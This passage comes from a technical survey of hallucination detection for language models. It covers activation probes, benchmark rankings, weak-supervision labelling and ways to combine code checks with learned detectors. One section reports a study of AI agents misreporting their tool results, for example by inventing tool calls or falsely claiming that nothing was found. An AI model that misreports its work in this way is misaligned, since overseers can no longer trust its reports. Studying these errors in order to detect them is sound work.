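BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the score $p$ moves away from the label $y$. The first term covers every token $i$, with a weight $a_i$ of 10 inside labelled spans and 1 elsewhere. The second term covers each span $s$ and uses only its highest-scoring token. To keep this second term low, a hallucinated span needs only one high-scoring token, while every token in a supported span must score low. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, gradually shifting the emphasis to the second term.

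A stronger version also trains small additions to the model's weights, a technique called *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). The table gives the AUC of both versions on answers to LongFact, a set of fact-seeking prompts. Each probe scored answers from its own model.

| Model | Simple probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.820 | 0.873 |
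| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.838 | 0.895 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.848 | 0.889 |

For the two Llama models, the researchers also tested perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy, none of which had an AUC above 0.76 on these answers. The probes' advantage is smaller for short answers. On TriviaQA, token entropy had an AUC of 0.938 for the smaller Llama model, compared with 0.918 for the simple probe and 0.965 for the LoRA probe. This test included only questions on which five sampled answers were all right or all wrong, which probably removed the hardest cases.

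LoRA changes what the model writes as well as how well the probe works. Without a penalty on changes to the model's output, the smaller Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. With the penalty, the score was 71.2% and the AUC was only slightly lower.

Besides hand-checking 50 spans, the researchers tested the labels by having a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages and insert 904 errors. The labelling system caught 729 of these (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It missed the other 175 errors because it never picked out those spans, and it correctly labelled every inserted error it did pick out.

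If a fifth of the entities in real answers were hallucinated, a system with these error rates would correctly flag about 16 in every 100 entities and wrongly flag about 13, so nearly half of its positive labels would be wrong. The researchers also warn that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than ordinary model output.

The same system labelled the test answers, so the AUC measures how well the probe predicts Claude's labels, including their mistakes. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4 on 224 test answers raised the AUC by only about 0.01. This is mildly reassuring, but two models from the same company may well make the same mistakes.

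The researchers acknowledge that their method targets invented entities, while many errors assert a false relationship between real ones. It also doesn't explicitly target faulty reasoning or contradictions of a supplied document. With the threshold set to flag 10% of supported entities, the LoRA probes caught about 70% of hallucinated ones, which they consider too few for practical use.

They also tried stopping the larger Llama model whenever the detector scored a token above 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 per 100 questions, but correct answers also fell, from about 21 to 10.

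### How the ranking of detectors changes between tasks

*OpenHalDet*, from June 2026, compares 16 detection methods, one of them in two versions, on 17 datasets. One family of methods uses only the response text, another uses token probabilities, and a third uses the model's internal activations. Within each dataset, all the methods score the same responses from the same model.

The next table gives the AUC of three methods on Llama-3.1-8B's responses, and the best AUC of any method on each task. *SelfCheck-NLI* samples five more answers and measures how strongly they contradict each sentence of the response, so its premise is the model's own output rather than a source text. *Self-evaluation* prompts the model to check whether its own answer is right. *SAPLMA*, like PRISM and MIND, is a classifier trained on activations.

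| Task | SelfCheck-NLI | Self-evaluation | SAPLMA | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.81 | PRISM, 0.82 |
| Answers from retrieved text | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.78 | PRISM, 0.80 |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | PRISM, 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | MIND, 0.84 |
| Science theorems | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.70 | PRISM, 0.81 |
| Code | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 | EigenScore, 0.72 |
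| Tool use | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.93 | SAPLMA, 0.93 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.68 | SelfCheck-BERT, 0.74 |

SAPLMA came first on tool use, second on question answering and ninth on science theorems. CCS, which finds a direction in the activations without labels, came last on question answering and fourth on science theorems. A detector chosen because it does well on trivia questions could therefore do poorly on another task.

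The ranking of the families also changes. For this model, text-only methods had the highest average on question answering and summaries, probability methods on retrieved text, code and multilingual reading, and activation methods on the other three tasks. But these averages are often very close, and the choice of method matters more than the choice of family. On question answering, the family averages were 0.70, 0.68 and 0.70, while individual activation methods ranged from 0.56 to 0.82.

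Extra computation doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In a timing test with a smaller Llama model, perplexity took 4.5 seconds per 100 responses, while SelfCheck-NLI took 441 because it needs five extra answers for each response. Averaged over the four datasets in that test, the AUC was 0.773 for perplexity and 0.770 for SelfCheck-NLI.

Small differences on the benchmark are hard to trust, partly because GPT-4o mini labelled all the responses, even for code, where running tests would have given more direct evidence. Some test sets are also tiny, since the benchmark tests on a fifth of each dataset and HumanEval, one of the two code datasets, has only 164 problems.

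The benchmark also seems to have reversed scores that ranked sound responses as more suspicious. None of the published AUCs is below 0.50, although many are only just above it, and a weak detector should sometimes fall below 0.50 by chance. The benchmark's documentation mentions a rule for orienting scores. Reversing scores is a concern because someone without labelled examples wouldn't know when to do it.

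### Evidence by type of error

The benchmark and the entity probe's AUCs don't separate types of error, so they can't test the common expectation that learned detectors catch reversed relations, negation and unsupported inference but miss small numerical changes and plausible invented identifiers. The reasoning is that a reversed relation changes the meaning of a sentence, whereas a model that has learned general patterns barely distinguishes 1813 from 1831. A few studies test parts of this expectation.

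Model errors tend to look plausible. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 375 deliberately wrong numerical answers in HaluEval, a hallucination dataset, and found that most had the same number of digits as the correct figure. In a Japanese dataset of errors from ordinary responses, models often replaced one name with another of the same kind, such as a different former prime minister.

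Detectors also seem more likely to miss an error when the answer resembles the truth. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) compared the errors that a detector caught and missed in financial question answering. Whether it missed an error depended on how many entity words the answer shared with the correct one and how much of its wording came from the source. This pattern held for seven of the nine error categories, but not for entity hallucinations.

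Detectors mostly do poorly on numerical errors. In *FRED* (2025), two detectors built on the small model Phi-4-mini did badly on numerical errors in financial questions, and tended to miss them more than raise false alarms. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested statistics computed from a model's internal states. On the most severe errors, the best AUC was 0.92 for mathematics and 0.75 for history, but only 0.65 for counting. Milder errors were harder to detect in all three.

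Some methods do catch wrong numbers. The entity probe performed about equally well across types of entity, including dates. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts audited 606 flags from an automatic verifier and confirmed only 284 as true hallucinations. Of the distinct errors they confirmed, 42.4% were wrong numerical thresholds. The audit covered only what the verifier had flagged, so it can't show how many wrong thresholds the verifier missed.

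*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) has the most detailed breakdown. It tests claims by AI agents about the results of their tools. Self-consistency methods look for disagreement between repeated answers. The "text patterns" column is a simple rule-based search, and "receipts" is the paper's own system, which largely checks claims against a stored record of each tool call. The figures are the percentages of errors detected:

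| Error | Self-consistency | Text patterns | Receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference stated as fact | 55 | 15 | 82 |
| Wrong count | 52 | 45 | 88 |
| Invented source | 48 | 12 | 78 |
| Wrong fact | 41 | 30 | 89 |
| Invented tool call | 38 | 20 | 94 |
| False claim that nothing was found | 35 | 25 | 91 |

Self-consistency did best on unsupported inference, as expected, but still missed 45% of it. It did almost as well on wrong counts, which it should have missed if the expectation were right. It did worst on false claims that nothing was found, the closest error type in the table to negation errors, though a detector that compares a sentence with its source might do better on these. The detection rates also don't show how many sound claims each method would flag.

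The evidence on relation errors is indirect. *FRED*'s best detector, based on Phi-4, had lower recall than precision on relation errors and the opposite on entity errors. This suggests it tended to miss wrong relations, although the paper notes that the boundary between the two categories is unclear. None of these studies reports a separate detection rate for reversed relations or a dropped "not", so the claim that learned detectors catch them is plausible but untested.

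Results on invented identifiers are mixed. Self-consistency caught about half of the invented sources. The judge that Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested did poorly on invented imports, but Claude Sonnet 5 did well on invented citations in Ali and Elawady's small pilot. A large recent model may recognise that a famous author never wrote a certain paper, but that depends on its training data, and it can't check a package that someone registered last week.

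### New subjects and new models

A detector learns whatever features correlated with errors in its training data, and some of these may have little to do with truth. Answer length, which predicted ROUGE-L's labels well, is an example. If long answers are often wrong in one dataset and usually right in another, a detector that relies on length will fail when it is trained on one and used on the other.

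When the subject changes, a detector can still rank responses well but need a different threshold. Suppose unfamiliar vocabulary raises $z$ by 1 for every response in a new field, right or wrong. The order of the responses stays the same, and so does the AUC. But a sound response that would have scored 0.65 now scores 0.83 and crosses a threshold of 0.8. A user therefore needs some labelled examples from the new field to reset the threshold.

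The entity probes transferred fairly well between models. When *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* applied a probe built on one model to text from another, the AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the probe's own model. Text from larger models was harder to score, perhaps because it contained correct facts that the probe's smaller model had never learned.

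Probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text. The loss was under 0.05 when probes trained on long text were tested on short answers. The larger loss is inconvenient because short answers take much less work to label.

The LoRA probe for the larger Llama model matched its LongFact result on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations left out of training, with an AUC of 0.906. The training prompts already included medical topics, so this is weaker evidence that the probe works in a new field than that it works on new questions.

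The same method can also perform differently depending on which model generated the text. In *OpenHalDet*, self-evaluation on retrieved text had an AUC of 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.57 for Qwen3-8B. SEP, an activation probe, scored 0.81 on question answering for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.66 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. These figures probably overstate how well trained detectors would perform on a new dataset, because the detectors were trained on one part of each dataset and tested on another part.

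### Scores without evidence

Some detectors work without a source to compare the response with. The entity probe was trained on labels made with web searches, but when it runs, its only inputs are the model's activations. These probably reflect how familiar the model is with a name or date. The study cites earlier interpretability research that found directions in activation space corresponding to whether a model knows an entity.

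Familiarity is useful but indirect evidence that a claim is true. A detector that relies on it may well catch the invented article about Davy and Faraday. It is less likely to catch the claim that reverses who hired whom, because both names are familiar, and it could wrongly flag a true detail about an obscure chemist.

Training also cannot teach a detector to separate responses that give it the same features. Suppose 100 responses have identical features and 30 of them are wrong. The detector has to give all 100 the same score, and the best score is 0.3, so any threshold will flag all of them or none. To separate the 30 from the 70, the detector needs information that differs between them, such as a search result or a registry entry.

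A better-trained detector can extract more from the features, but the language model may have learned a popular falsehood as firmly as a fact. It would then repeat the falsehood with high probability, so the answer would appear sound when judged by perplexity or by comparing repeated answers.

Asking the model directly has the same weakness. In the entity-probe study, asking the two Llama models whether their own answers were hallucinated gave an AUC of 0.81 to 0.89 for short trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 for sentences in long responses. Training the models on this question barely helped.

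vLLM's system avoids guessing in such cases. If a question calls for facts but no tool has returned any, it doesn't run the token classifier at all. It attaches a warning that the response is unverified, much as a citation checker returns "unresolved" when its databases can't settle the matter.

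## Training a detector on labels made by code

A trained detector needs many labelled examples. The ones for the entity probe in the previous section cost about $15,000, but labels from a code check are often almost free. Training on cheap, imperfect labels like these is called *weak supervision*.

The main reason to train a detector on a check's labels is that the check often can't run once the model is in use. String matching needs a reference answer, which a quiz dataset supplies but a real user doesn't. A citation lookup depends on outside databases, which can be slow or limit requests. Some checks also leave some cases undecided. Zhao and colleagues' lookup left at least 36% of each model's citations unresolved, whereas a detector scores every citation.

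In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) use a program to label a model's answers to questions. The program passes an answer if it contains a reference answer, or if a numerical representation of its meaning is close enough to that of a reference answer. When the passage doesn't contain the information needed to answer the question, the program passes a response only if it includes a phrase such as "cannot determine". The researchers then train probes on the model's activations using these labels, and the probes need no reference answers.

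However, they also had a language model judge every answer and used the judge's labels for their main experiments. *CHORD* (2026) uses a judge too, because ROUGE-L mislabels too many answers. In *HIVE* (2026), a judge labels each answer first, and code that compares the answer with the reference may then revise the label. Code is more useful as the main source of labels when it can create the errors itself, search a database or compare two programs.

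### Errors inserted by rules

In 2019, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues trained a detector called FactCC on errors that a program had inserted into sentences from news articles (*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*). The program either negated a verb or swapped a pronoun, a name or a number, and labelled the altered sentence "inconsistent". For the "consistent" class, it used original sentences and paraphrases made by translating a sentence into another language and back. This produced 1,003,355 training examples without human labelling.

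The researchers tested FactCC on 503 sentences from real summarisation systems that they had labelled by hand. Its accuracy averaged 74% over the two classes, where guessing would give 50%. The same kind of model trained on existing datasets for natural language inference or fact-checking scored about 52%. FactCC's labels were cheaper, but the errors in its training data were much more like the ones it had to find.

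The rules also limited what the detector learned. Most of its mistakes involved summaries that violated common sense, errors that people notice easily but that are hard to produce with a rule. Some of the inserted errors were also unrealistic. One swap turned the football coach Guy Luzon into "Charlton coach Bordeaux", because the program put people and places in the same group. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) criticises the method because rules can't imitate every type of error. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) adds that FactCC fails on summaries that reword the source heavily. This mattered less in 2019 than it would now, because summarisers then mostly paraphrased single sentences.

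### Predicting the result of a citation lookup

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, from March 2026, M.Z. Naser trained a classifier to predict whether a database lookup would find a citation. Ten models wrote 69,557 citations on topics in engineering, AI, medicine and climate science. A program searched three databases for each one and scored the best match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. It labelled a citation "real" if the best match scored at least 80 and "hallucinated" otherwise.

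The classifier has no access to the databases and uses 27 features of the citation's text, such as the number of words in the title, the number of authors, the age of the paper and whether there is a DOI. The best version had an AUC of 0.876 in five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the citations is predicted by a classifier trained on the other four fifths. Naser also trained the classifier on citations from nine of the models and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each model in turn. The AUC then averaged 0.834 and ranged from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o mini.

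Author names were among the most useful clues. Only 5% of the citations labelled "hallucinated" included "et al.", compared with 22% of the real ones. Naser suggests running the classifier before the lookup and estimates that this would avoid 40–60% of the database searches.

But many of the labels appear to be wrong. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 225 of the citations:

| Match score | Label used for training | Found to be real |
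|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | real | 75 of 75 |
| 65 to 79 | hallucinated | 71 of 75 |
| Below 65 | hallucinated | 8 of 75 |

The middle group contains 58.3% of the citations labelled "hallucinated". If these samples are representative, about 60% of all "hallucinated" labels are on citations of papers that exist. A citation can fall into this group just by leaving out a subtitle. For example, a citation with six words of a ten-word title gets 36 points for the title and at most 76 in total. The Keller reference from the section on citations would count as real, because its exact title and correct year get 80 points even with no correct authors.

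The prompts may also have made the classifier's task easier. Some asked the model to recall papers from memory, while others supplied a list of real papers to choose from. The lookup labelled 74.1% of citations "hallucinated" when models recalled recent papers and 55.0% when they recalled classic ones, but only 41.7% overall, so the rate for citations chosen from a list must have been much lower. If the lists had a distinctive format, the classifier could have learned to recognise it. Testing the classifier only on citations recalled from memory would rule this out.

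### Labelling lines of code by comparing two programs

Running a faulty program can show that something is wrong without showing which line to blame. Andriushchenko, Garaev and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection in Automatic Code Generation*, get line labels by comparing the faulty program with a correct one. They use *diff*, a standard tool that lists the lines to remove and add to turn one text into another. For the pandas example from the section on code, the result would look like this:

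```diff
 import pandas as pd

-sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv", skip_empty=True)
+sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv", skip_blank_lines=True)
 print(sales["price"].mean())
```

The procedure labels every line with a minus sign "hallucinated". If the model left out a line, the faulty program has no line to label, so the procedure labels the line after the gap. That rule doesn't apply to the `print` line here, because the added line replaces a removed one.

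The programs came from an existing collection of Python writing tasks and Java repair tasks. Any line that differs from the correct version is labelled "hallucinated", so the label also covers ordinary bugs.

The detector is a small neural network that uses the activations of the model that wrote the code, the probabilities of that model's most likely tokens, and its *attention weights*, which measure how much each token draws on earlier ones. It combines these into a score for each line. Running the detector makes code generation take 10–30% longer.

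The table compares it with other methods using the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, as with AUC, but a random ranking scores about the share of lines that are hallucinated, roughly 0.2 to 0.3 here. DSC stands for DeepSeek-Coder.

| Method | DSC 1.3B | DSC 6.7B | DSC 33B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.313 | 0.201 | 0.205 | 0.303 |
| Perplexity | 0.240 | 0.215 | 0.163 | 0.202 |
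| Attention score | 0.493 | 0.336 | 0.303 | 0.454 |
| SAPLMA | 0.669 | 0.570 | 0.579 | 0.735 |
| New detector | 0.719 | 0.606 | 0.575 | 0.811 |

The first two methods after random need no training. Attention score, computed from the attention weights, was the best of the four training-free methods tested, and the other three did no better than random on average. The new detector averaged 0.678, compared with 0.397 for attention score. It beat SAPLMA, the activation classifier from the previous section, by an average of only 0.04, which is less than the statistical uncertainty of about 0.07. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on labelled activations, and little from the new design.

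The training also transferred poorly to another type of task. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a detector trained on Python writing scored 0.309 on Java repair, compared with 0.614 for one trained on repair and 0.255 for random scores.

The researchers checked the diff labels against their own hand labels for 205 programs. The diff found about 196 of the 262 hallucinated lines. It also flagged about 79 correct lines, often because the two programs used different variable names or spacing. In one case, it flagged lines in a correct function only because the function stored its total in `sum` and the reference solution used `num`. GPT-5.2 was much more accurate, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.93, compared with 0.72 and 0.75 for the diff.

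### Merging several checks into one label

If several checks can label the same response, a project can combine their results before training. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a widely applicable method in which each check votes for a label or abstains, and more accurate checks get more weight.

Suppose a quotation search is right 90% of the time, a number check 70% and a name check 60%. Assume also that half of all responses are hallucinated, that each check is equally accurate on hallucinated and sound responses, and that the checks make their mistakes independently. The probability that a response is hallucinated is then given by:

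$$\ln\frac{P(\text{hallucinated})}{P(\text{sound})} = \sum_j v_j \ln\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the accuracy of check $j$, and $v_j$ is 1 if it flags the response, −1 if it passes it and 0 if it abstains. The weights are 2.20 for the quotation search, 0.85 for the number check and 0.41 for the name check. If the quotation search flags a response and the other two checks pass it, the sum is 2.20 − 0.85 − 0.41, or about 0.94, and the probability is 0.72. A majority vote would have passed the response.

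The detector can train directly on the 0.72 probability. Its penalty is then 0.72 times the penalty it would get if the response were hallucinated, plus 0.28 times the penalty it would get if the response were sound, so uncertain labels influence it less than certain ones. Ratner and colleagues found that training on weighted labels gave better results than training on a plain average of the votes on each of six tasks, by 0.5 to 5.5 points.

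The probability depends heavily on the assumption that half the responses are hallucinated. If only one in ten were, the same three votes would give 0.22. Abstentions may also be informative. Most of the unresolved citations that Zhao and colleagues could settle by hand were fabricated, so counting "unresolved" as zero would discard evidence.

The formula needs the accuracy of each check, which normally requires human labels. But Ratner and colleagues estimate it from how often the checks agree. Under the same assumptions, if $A_{ij}$ is the share of responses on which checks $i$ and $j$ agree, then:

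$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

In the example, the quotation search would agree with the number check on 66% of responses and with the name check on 58%, while the number and name checks would agree with each other on 54%. That gives three equations with three unknowns. For the quotation search, the solution is:

$$2a_1 - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.16}{0.08}} = 0.8$$

So its accuracy is 0.9, and we can calculate this without any true labels. We do have to assume that the checks are better than chance, because the equations can't distinguish three good checks from three that are wrong as often as the good ones are right. Snorkel fits a statistical model to all the votes at once, but it uses the same information.

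### When checks share their mistakes

Checks often make the same mistakes. Two citation databases may both lack an obscure workshop paper, and if a program cuts a title short, every database search that uses it may fail. The formula then counts the same evidence more than once.

The extreme case is an exact copy of a check, which adds no information. In the example, the probability should therefore stay at 0.72 however many copies there are, but the formula gives:

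| Checks | Calculated probability |
|---|---|
| The original three | 0.72 |
| With a second copy of the quotation search | 0.96 |
| With a second copy of the number check | 0.52 |
| With a second and third copy of the number check | 0.32 |

With three copies of the number check, the label changes from hallucinated to sound.

Estimating the accuracies from agreement makes the problem worse, because checks that always agree appear very accurate. Suppose the third check is a copy of the number check instead of an independent name check. The two copies agree on every response, and each agrees with the quotation search on 66% of responses. The equations then give the number check an accuracy of 1.00 and the quotation search only 0.66. If the quotation search alone flags a response, the method gives that response a probability of 0 of being hallucinated, although the correct probability is 0.79.

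Ratner and colleagues give an even worse example, in which five checks always vote together but are right only half the time, and five independent checks are right 99% of the time. The method estimates that the useless checks are always right and the good ones are no better than chance.

Snorkel looks for pairs of checks that agree more often than their accuracies would explain, and adds a term to the model for each pair. On a pool of 125 checks that several people had written for the same task, this gave an F-score of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best set written by one person. A project with only a few checks can examine them by hand and count those that share a database or extraction step as one vote.

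### Whether the detector learned more than the check

A detector trained and tested on labels from the same check may only have learned to imitate that check. As with the entity probe, the test counts the check's mistakes as correct answers. A detector that reproduced the diff labels exactly would get a perfect score in Andriushchenko and colleagues' main test, but against the hand labels its precision would be 0.72 and its recall 0.75. A detector that flagged every hallucinated line and no others would score lower on the diff labels.

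This may explain some of the citation classifier's strong result. If about 60% of Naser's "hallucinated" labels belong to real papers, a detector that perfectly separated real papers from invented ones would have an AUC of about 0.70 on those labels, because it could do no better than chance at identifying which real papers had failed the lookup. The classifier's AUC is 0.876, so it must have learned something about which real papers fail. Part of this could come from the scoring rule. For example, a citation without a year can't score more than 80, and one of the classifier's features records whether the year is missing.

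The 0.70 is a rough estimate because it depends on a language model's judgments of 150 citations. Some citations of real papers may also have had garbled titles or wrong authors, which a user may want to know about. But in flagging these, the classifier would be detecting badly formed citations, which is a different task from detecting invented papers.

A detector won't necessarily copy the mistakes in its labels, because random mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose a detector can distinguish two groups of 100 responses, one with 90 hallucinated responses and the other with 10. If a check mislabels 20% of responses at random, it will flag about 74 in the first group and 26 in the second. The detector will still learn that responses in the first group are much more likely to be hallucinated. Systematic mistakes don't cancel out like this. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that many of their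 detector's false alarms involved `if` statements, which the diff had often wrongly labelled as hallucinated.

They also repeated their experiment with labels from GPT-5.2 for both training and testing. The detector's score fell from 0.606 to 0.499, though it remained the best method. They conclude that the noise in the diff labels doesn't affect their findings. That seems fair for the ranking of methods, but the fall suggests that part of the original score came from predicting quirks of the diff labels. The comparison isn't entirely reliable, because the published scores for the attention score method and for prompting a language model are identical in both experiments, although new test labels should have changed them.

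Better evidence comes from testing the check and the detector on the same human labels, since a detector that only imitates the check shouldn't do better than it. Ratner and colleagues made this comparison on four tasks that involve finding relationships in text, such as which chemicals cause which diseases. The table gives the F-score and recall of the merged checks and of a neural network trained on their labels:

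| Task | F-score, checks | F-score, network | Recall, checks | Recall, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions | 33.8 | 54.1 | 21.6 | 39.2 |
| Pain in health records | 74.9 | 81.4 | 72.9 | 82.6 |
| Chemicals and diseases | 38.5 | 45.3 | 30.4 | 54.3 |
| Married couples in the news | 57.4 | 54.2 | 62.1 | 61.6 |

The network did better on three of the tasks and worse on the fourth. Most of the improvement came from higher recall, because the network could label cases on which every check had abstained. For example, it correctly identified the link between a disease and a chemical in "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", which contains none of the phrases that the 33 checks looked for. An equivalent test for hallucinations would be to have people label a sample of unresolved citations and see how well the detector ranks them.

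Another option is to give the detector information that the check doesn't use. Ratner and colleagues wrote checks that read radiologists' reports, then used the labels to train a classifier that saw only the X-ray images. The classifier couldn't copy the checks' rules about wording, and its AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.76 for one trained on human labels. Similarly, a probe that reads activations doesn't see the database when its labels come from one. A classifier that reads the citation's text shares more information with the check, and removing the author and year features would show how much it depends on them.

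All of these tests need some human labels, and even a few may be more useful than they seem. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) tested several weak supervision methods on language tasks and found that the methods did no better than the weak labels themselves without clean labels to guide training. With more than ten clean examples per class, training directly on them could beat the weak supervision methods on most datasets.

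## Combining code checks and a learned detector into one verdict

A database search can flag the invented article in the Davy response, and a learned detector may catch the reversed hiring. To catch both errors, someone has to run both methods and decide what to do when they disagree. This section covers merging their results into a verdict, whereas the previous section covered merging several checks into labels for training a detector.

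There are five common designs:

| Design | Rule | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Check first | The check's verdict stands wherever it reaches one, and the detector labels the rest | The check is very accurate on the errors it covers and can return "unresolved" |
| Either | Flag the response if the check or the detector flags it | A missed hallucination costs much more than a false alarm |
| Both | Flag the response only if the check and the detector both flag it | Each method alone raises too many false alarms |
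| Cascade | A cheap stage settles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a more expensive stage | The best method is too slow or costly to run on everything |
| Second classifier | A further model takes all the scores as features and learns how to weigh them | Labelled examples are available and resemble future responses |

### A worked example of "either" and "both"

Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are hallucinated. A code check has a recall of 0.40 and a false-positive rate of 0.005, and a learned detector has 0.70 and 0.08. (These numbers are invented, but the contrast between a narrow, precise check and a broader, noisier detector is realistic.)

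Assume also that the two methods make their errors independently. Among the hallucinated responses, the detector is then just as likely to miss one that the check caught as one that the check missed, and the same goes for false alarms among the sound responses. If the recalls are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the combined recalls are:

$$r_{\text{either}} = 1 - (1-r_1)(1-r_2), \qquad r_{\text{both}} = r_1 r_2$$

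The same formulas apply to the false-positive rates. "Either" misses a hallucination only if both methods miss it, which happens 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, of the time. The expected results are:

| Rule | Hallucinations flagged (of 100) | Sound responses flagged (of 900) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 40 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Detector alone | 70 | 72 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Either | 82 | 76.1 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
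| Both | 28 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.28 |

Adding the check to the detector under "either" finds 12 more hallucinations and adds about four false alarms. This is worthwhile because the check is precise. Nearly all the false alarms still come from the detector, so if a precision of 0.52 is too low, raising the detector's threshold is a better first step than changing the check.

Requiring both flags is less attractive here than it looks from precision alone, because it removes only about four of the code check's false alarms and misses 12 more hallucinations than the check does. It is more useful when neither method is precise. If the check also had a false-positive rate of 0.08, its precision alone would be 0.36, and requiring both flags would raise precision to 0.83.

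### When the two methods' errors overlap

Assuming independence simplifies the arithmetic, but the assumption may be false. If the detector's 70 hallucinations include all 40 that the check finds, "either" has a recall of 0.70. If the check finds all 30 that the detector misses, the recall is 1. The two methods' separate recalls therefore only limit the recall of "either" to between 0.70 and 1.

The recalls of "either" and "both" add up to the sum of the separate recalls, which is 1.10 here. So if "either" has a recall of 0.70, "both" has 0.40, and if "either" reaches 1, "both" falls to 0.10. False alarms vary much less, and "either" flags between 72 and 76.5 sound responses.

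There are reasons to expect errors at both ends of this range. A registry lookup catches invented packages even when their names are plausible, but plausible names may fool a detector. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, described earlier, a search for the quoted words would have caught most of the wrong court citations that GPT-5 missed. But all methods catch some of the same errors and miss some of the same ones. Two methods that share a step, such as extracting the title from a reference, will also tend to fail together. Measuring how much two methods' errors overlap requires labelled responses that both have scored.

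### Letting the check decide where it can

The "either" rule uses the check's flags but not its passes. Suppose the check also passes 450 of the sound responses and, by mistake, 5 hallucinated ones. That leaves about 500 responses unresolved, 55 of them hallucinated. If the detector performs as well on these as it does overall, it flags 38.5 of the hallucinated ones and about 36 of the sound ones.

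Adding the check's own flags gives a recall of 0.785 and a precision of 0.66. The check-first design misses 3.5 more hallucinations than "either" but raises about 36 fewer false alarms. If the check never confirmed anything, the two designs would give identical results.

The benefit depends on how much of the response a passed check clears. If finding a quotation in the source cleared the whole response, a response with a genuine quotation could pass despite a false claim that the detector had caught. The check should therefore overrule the detector only on the point the check has tested. In the Davy response, a date comparison would decide the year, a database would decide the article if it had enough evidence, and the detector would decide who hired whom. The response is then flagged if any of its claims is flagged.

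CHECK, a system for medical answers, adds human review to this design. Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, describe two parts that run in parallel. One compares the answer with a medical database, asking separately whether the database supports the answer and whether it contradicts it. If the database does neither, the result is a "coverage gap". The other part is a classifier that has no access to the database. Its features measure how confident several language models are in the answer's tokens, and how much their predictions change when the question is reworded. Fixed rules then combine the results:

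| Database | Classifier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Factual | Accept |
| Hallucination | Hallucination | Flag |
| Hallucination | Factual | A person reviews the answer, which may repeat an error from the training data |
| Fact | Hallucination | A person reviews the answer, which may contain an error of logic |
| Coverage gap | Either label | The classifier's label applies, and a person confirms it |

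Reviewing the responses on which the check and the detector disagree is sensible, but in the example with 1,000 responses, where the two are independent, reviewers would have to read about 130, of which 54 are hallucinated. If they made no mistakes, review would keep the recall of 0.82 and remove almost every false alarm. Reviewers would not see the 18 hallucinations that both methods miss.

The two parts of CHECK are less independent than they appear from the design. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, does the database comparison, so that stage isn't strictly a code check. The classifier is also trained on Llama's verdicts as labels, so it may have learned some of Llama's mistakes.

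The choice of training examples is another problem. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues used answers about clinical trials, written with either a curated summary of the trial or only its title. The answers written with summaries were mostly factual, and many of the hallucinations came from those written with only titles. The classifier had an AUC of 0.95 on this data, but it may have partly learned to recognise how much context the answering model had.

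According to the paper's abstract, CHECK reduced Llama's hallucination rate from 31% to 0.3%. The first rate is for answers written from titles alone and the second is for answers written from summaries, so the improvement comes from giving the model better information, not from combining two detectors. The same model also wrote and judged the answers. The database left gaps for 29% of the title-only answers and 2% of the summary-based ones, so the classifier is needed most when the answering model has the least information.

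In *HIVE*, described in the previous section, code can overrule a learned judge. Its rules also check whether an answer to a multi-part question covers enough of its parts, and they label the answer incorrect if the judge's output isn't valid JSON.

These rules produce labels for training and testing, and the finished detector doesn't run them. The detector and the judge are both built on Qwen2.5-7B, so they may make some of the same mistakes. The approach suits reference answers that are short and distinctive. With looser matching, a rule could override the judge's correct rejection of "Sydney, which replaced Canberra as the capital".

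### Passing doubtful cases to a more expensive method

A cascade needs a low-compute stage that can identify its own doubtful cases. For a citation lookup, these are the unresolved references. A detector that gives a score flags everything above an upper threshold, passes everything below a lower one, and sends the doubtful cases in between to the next stage.

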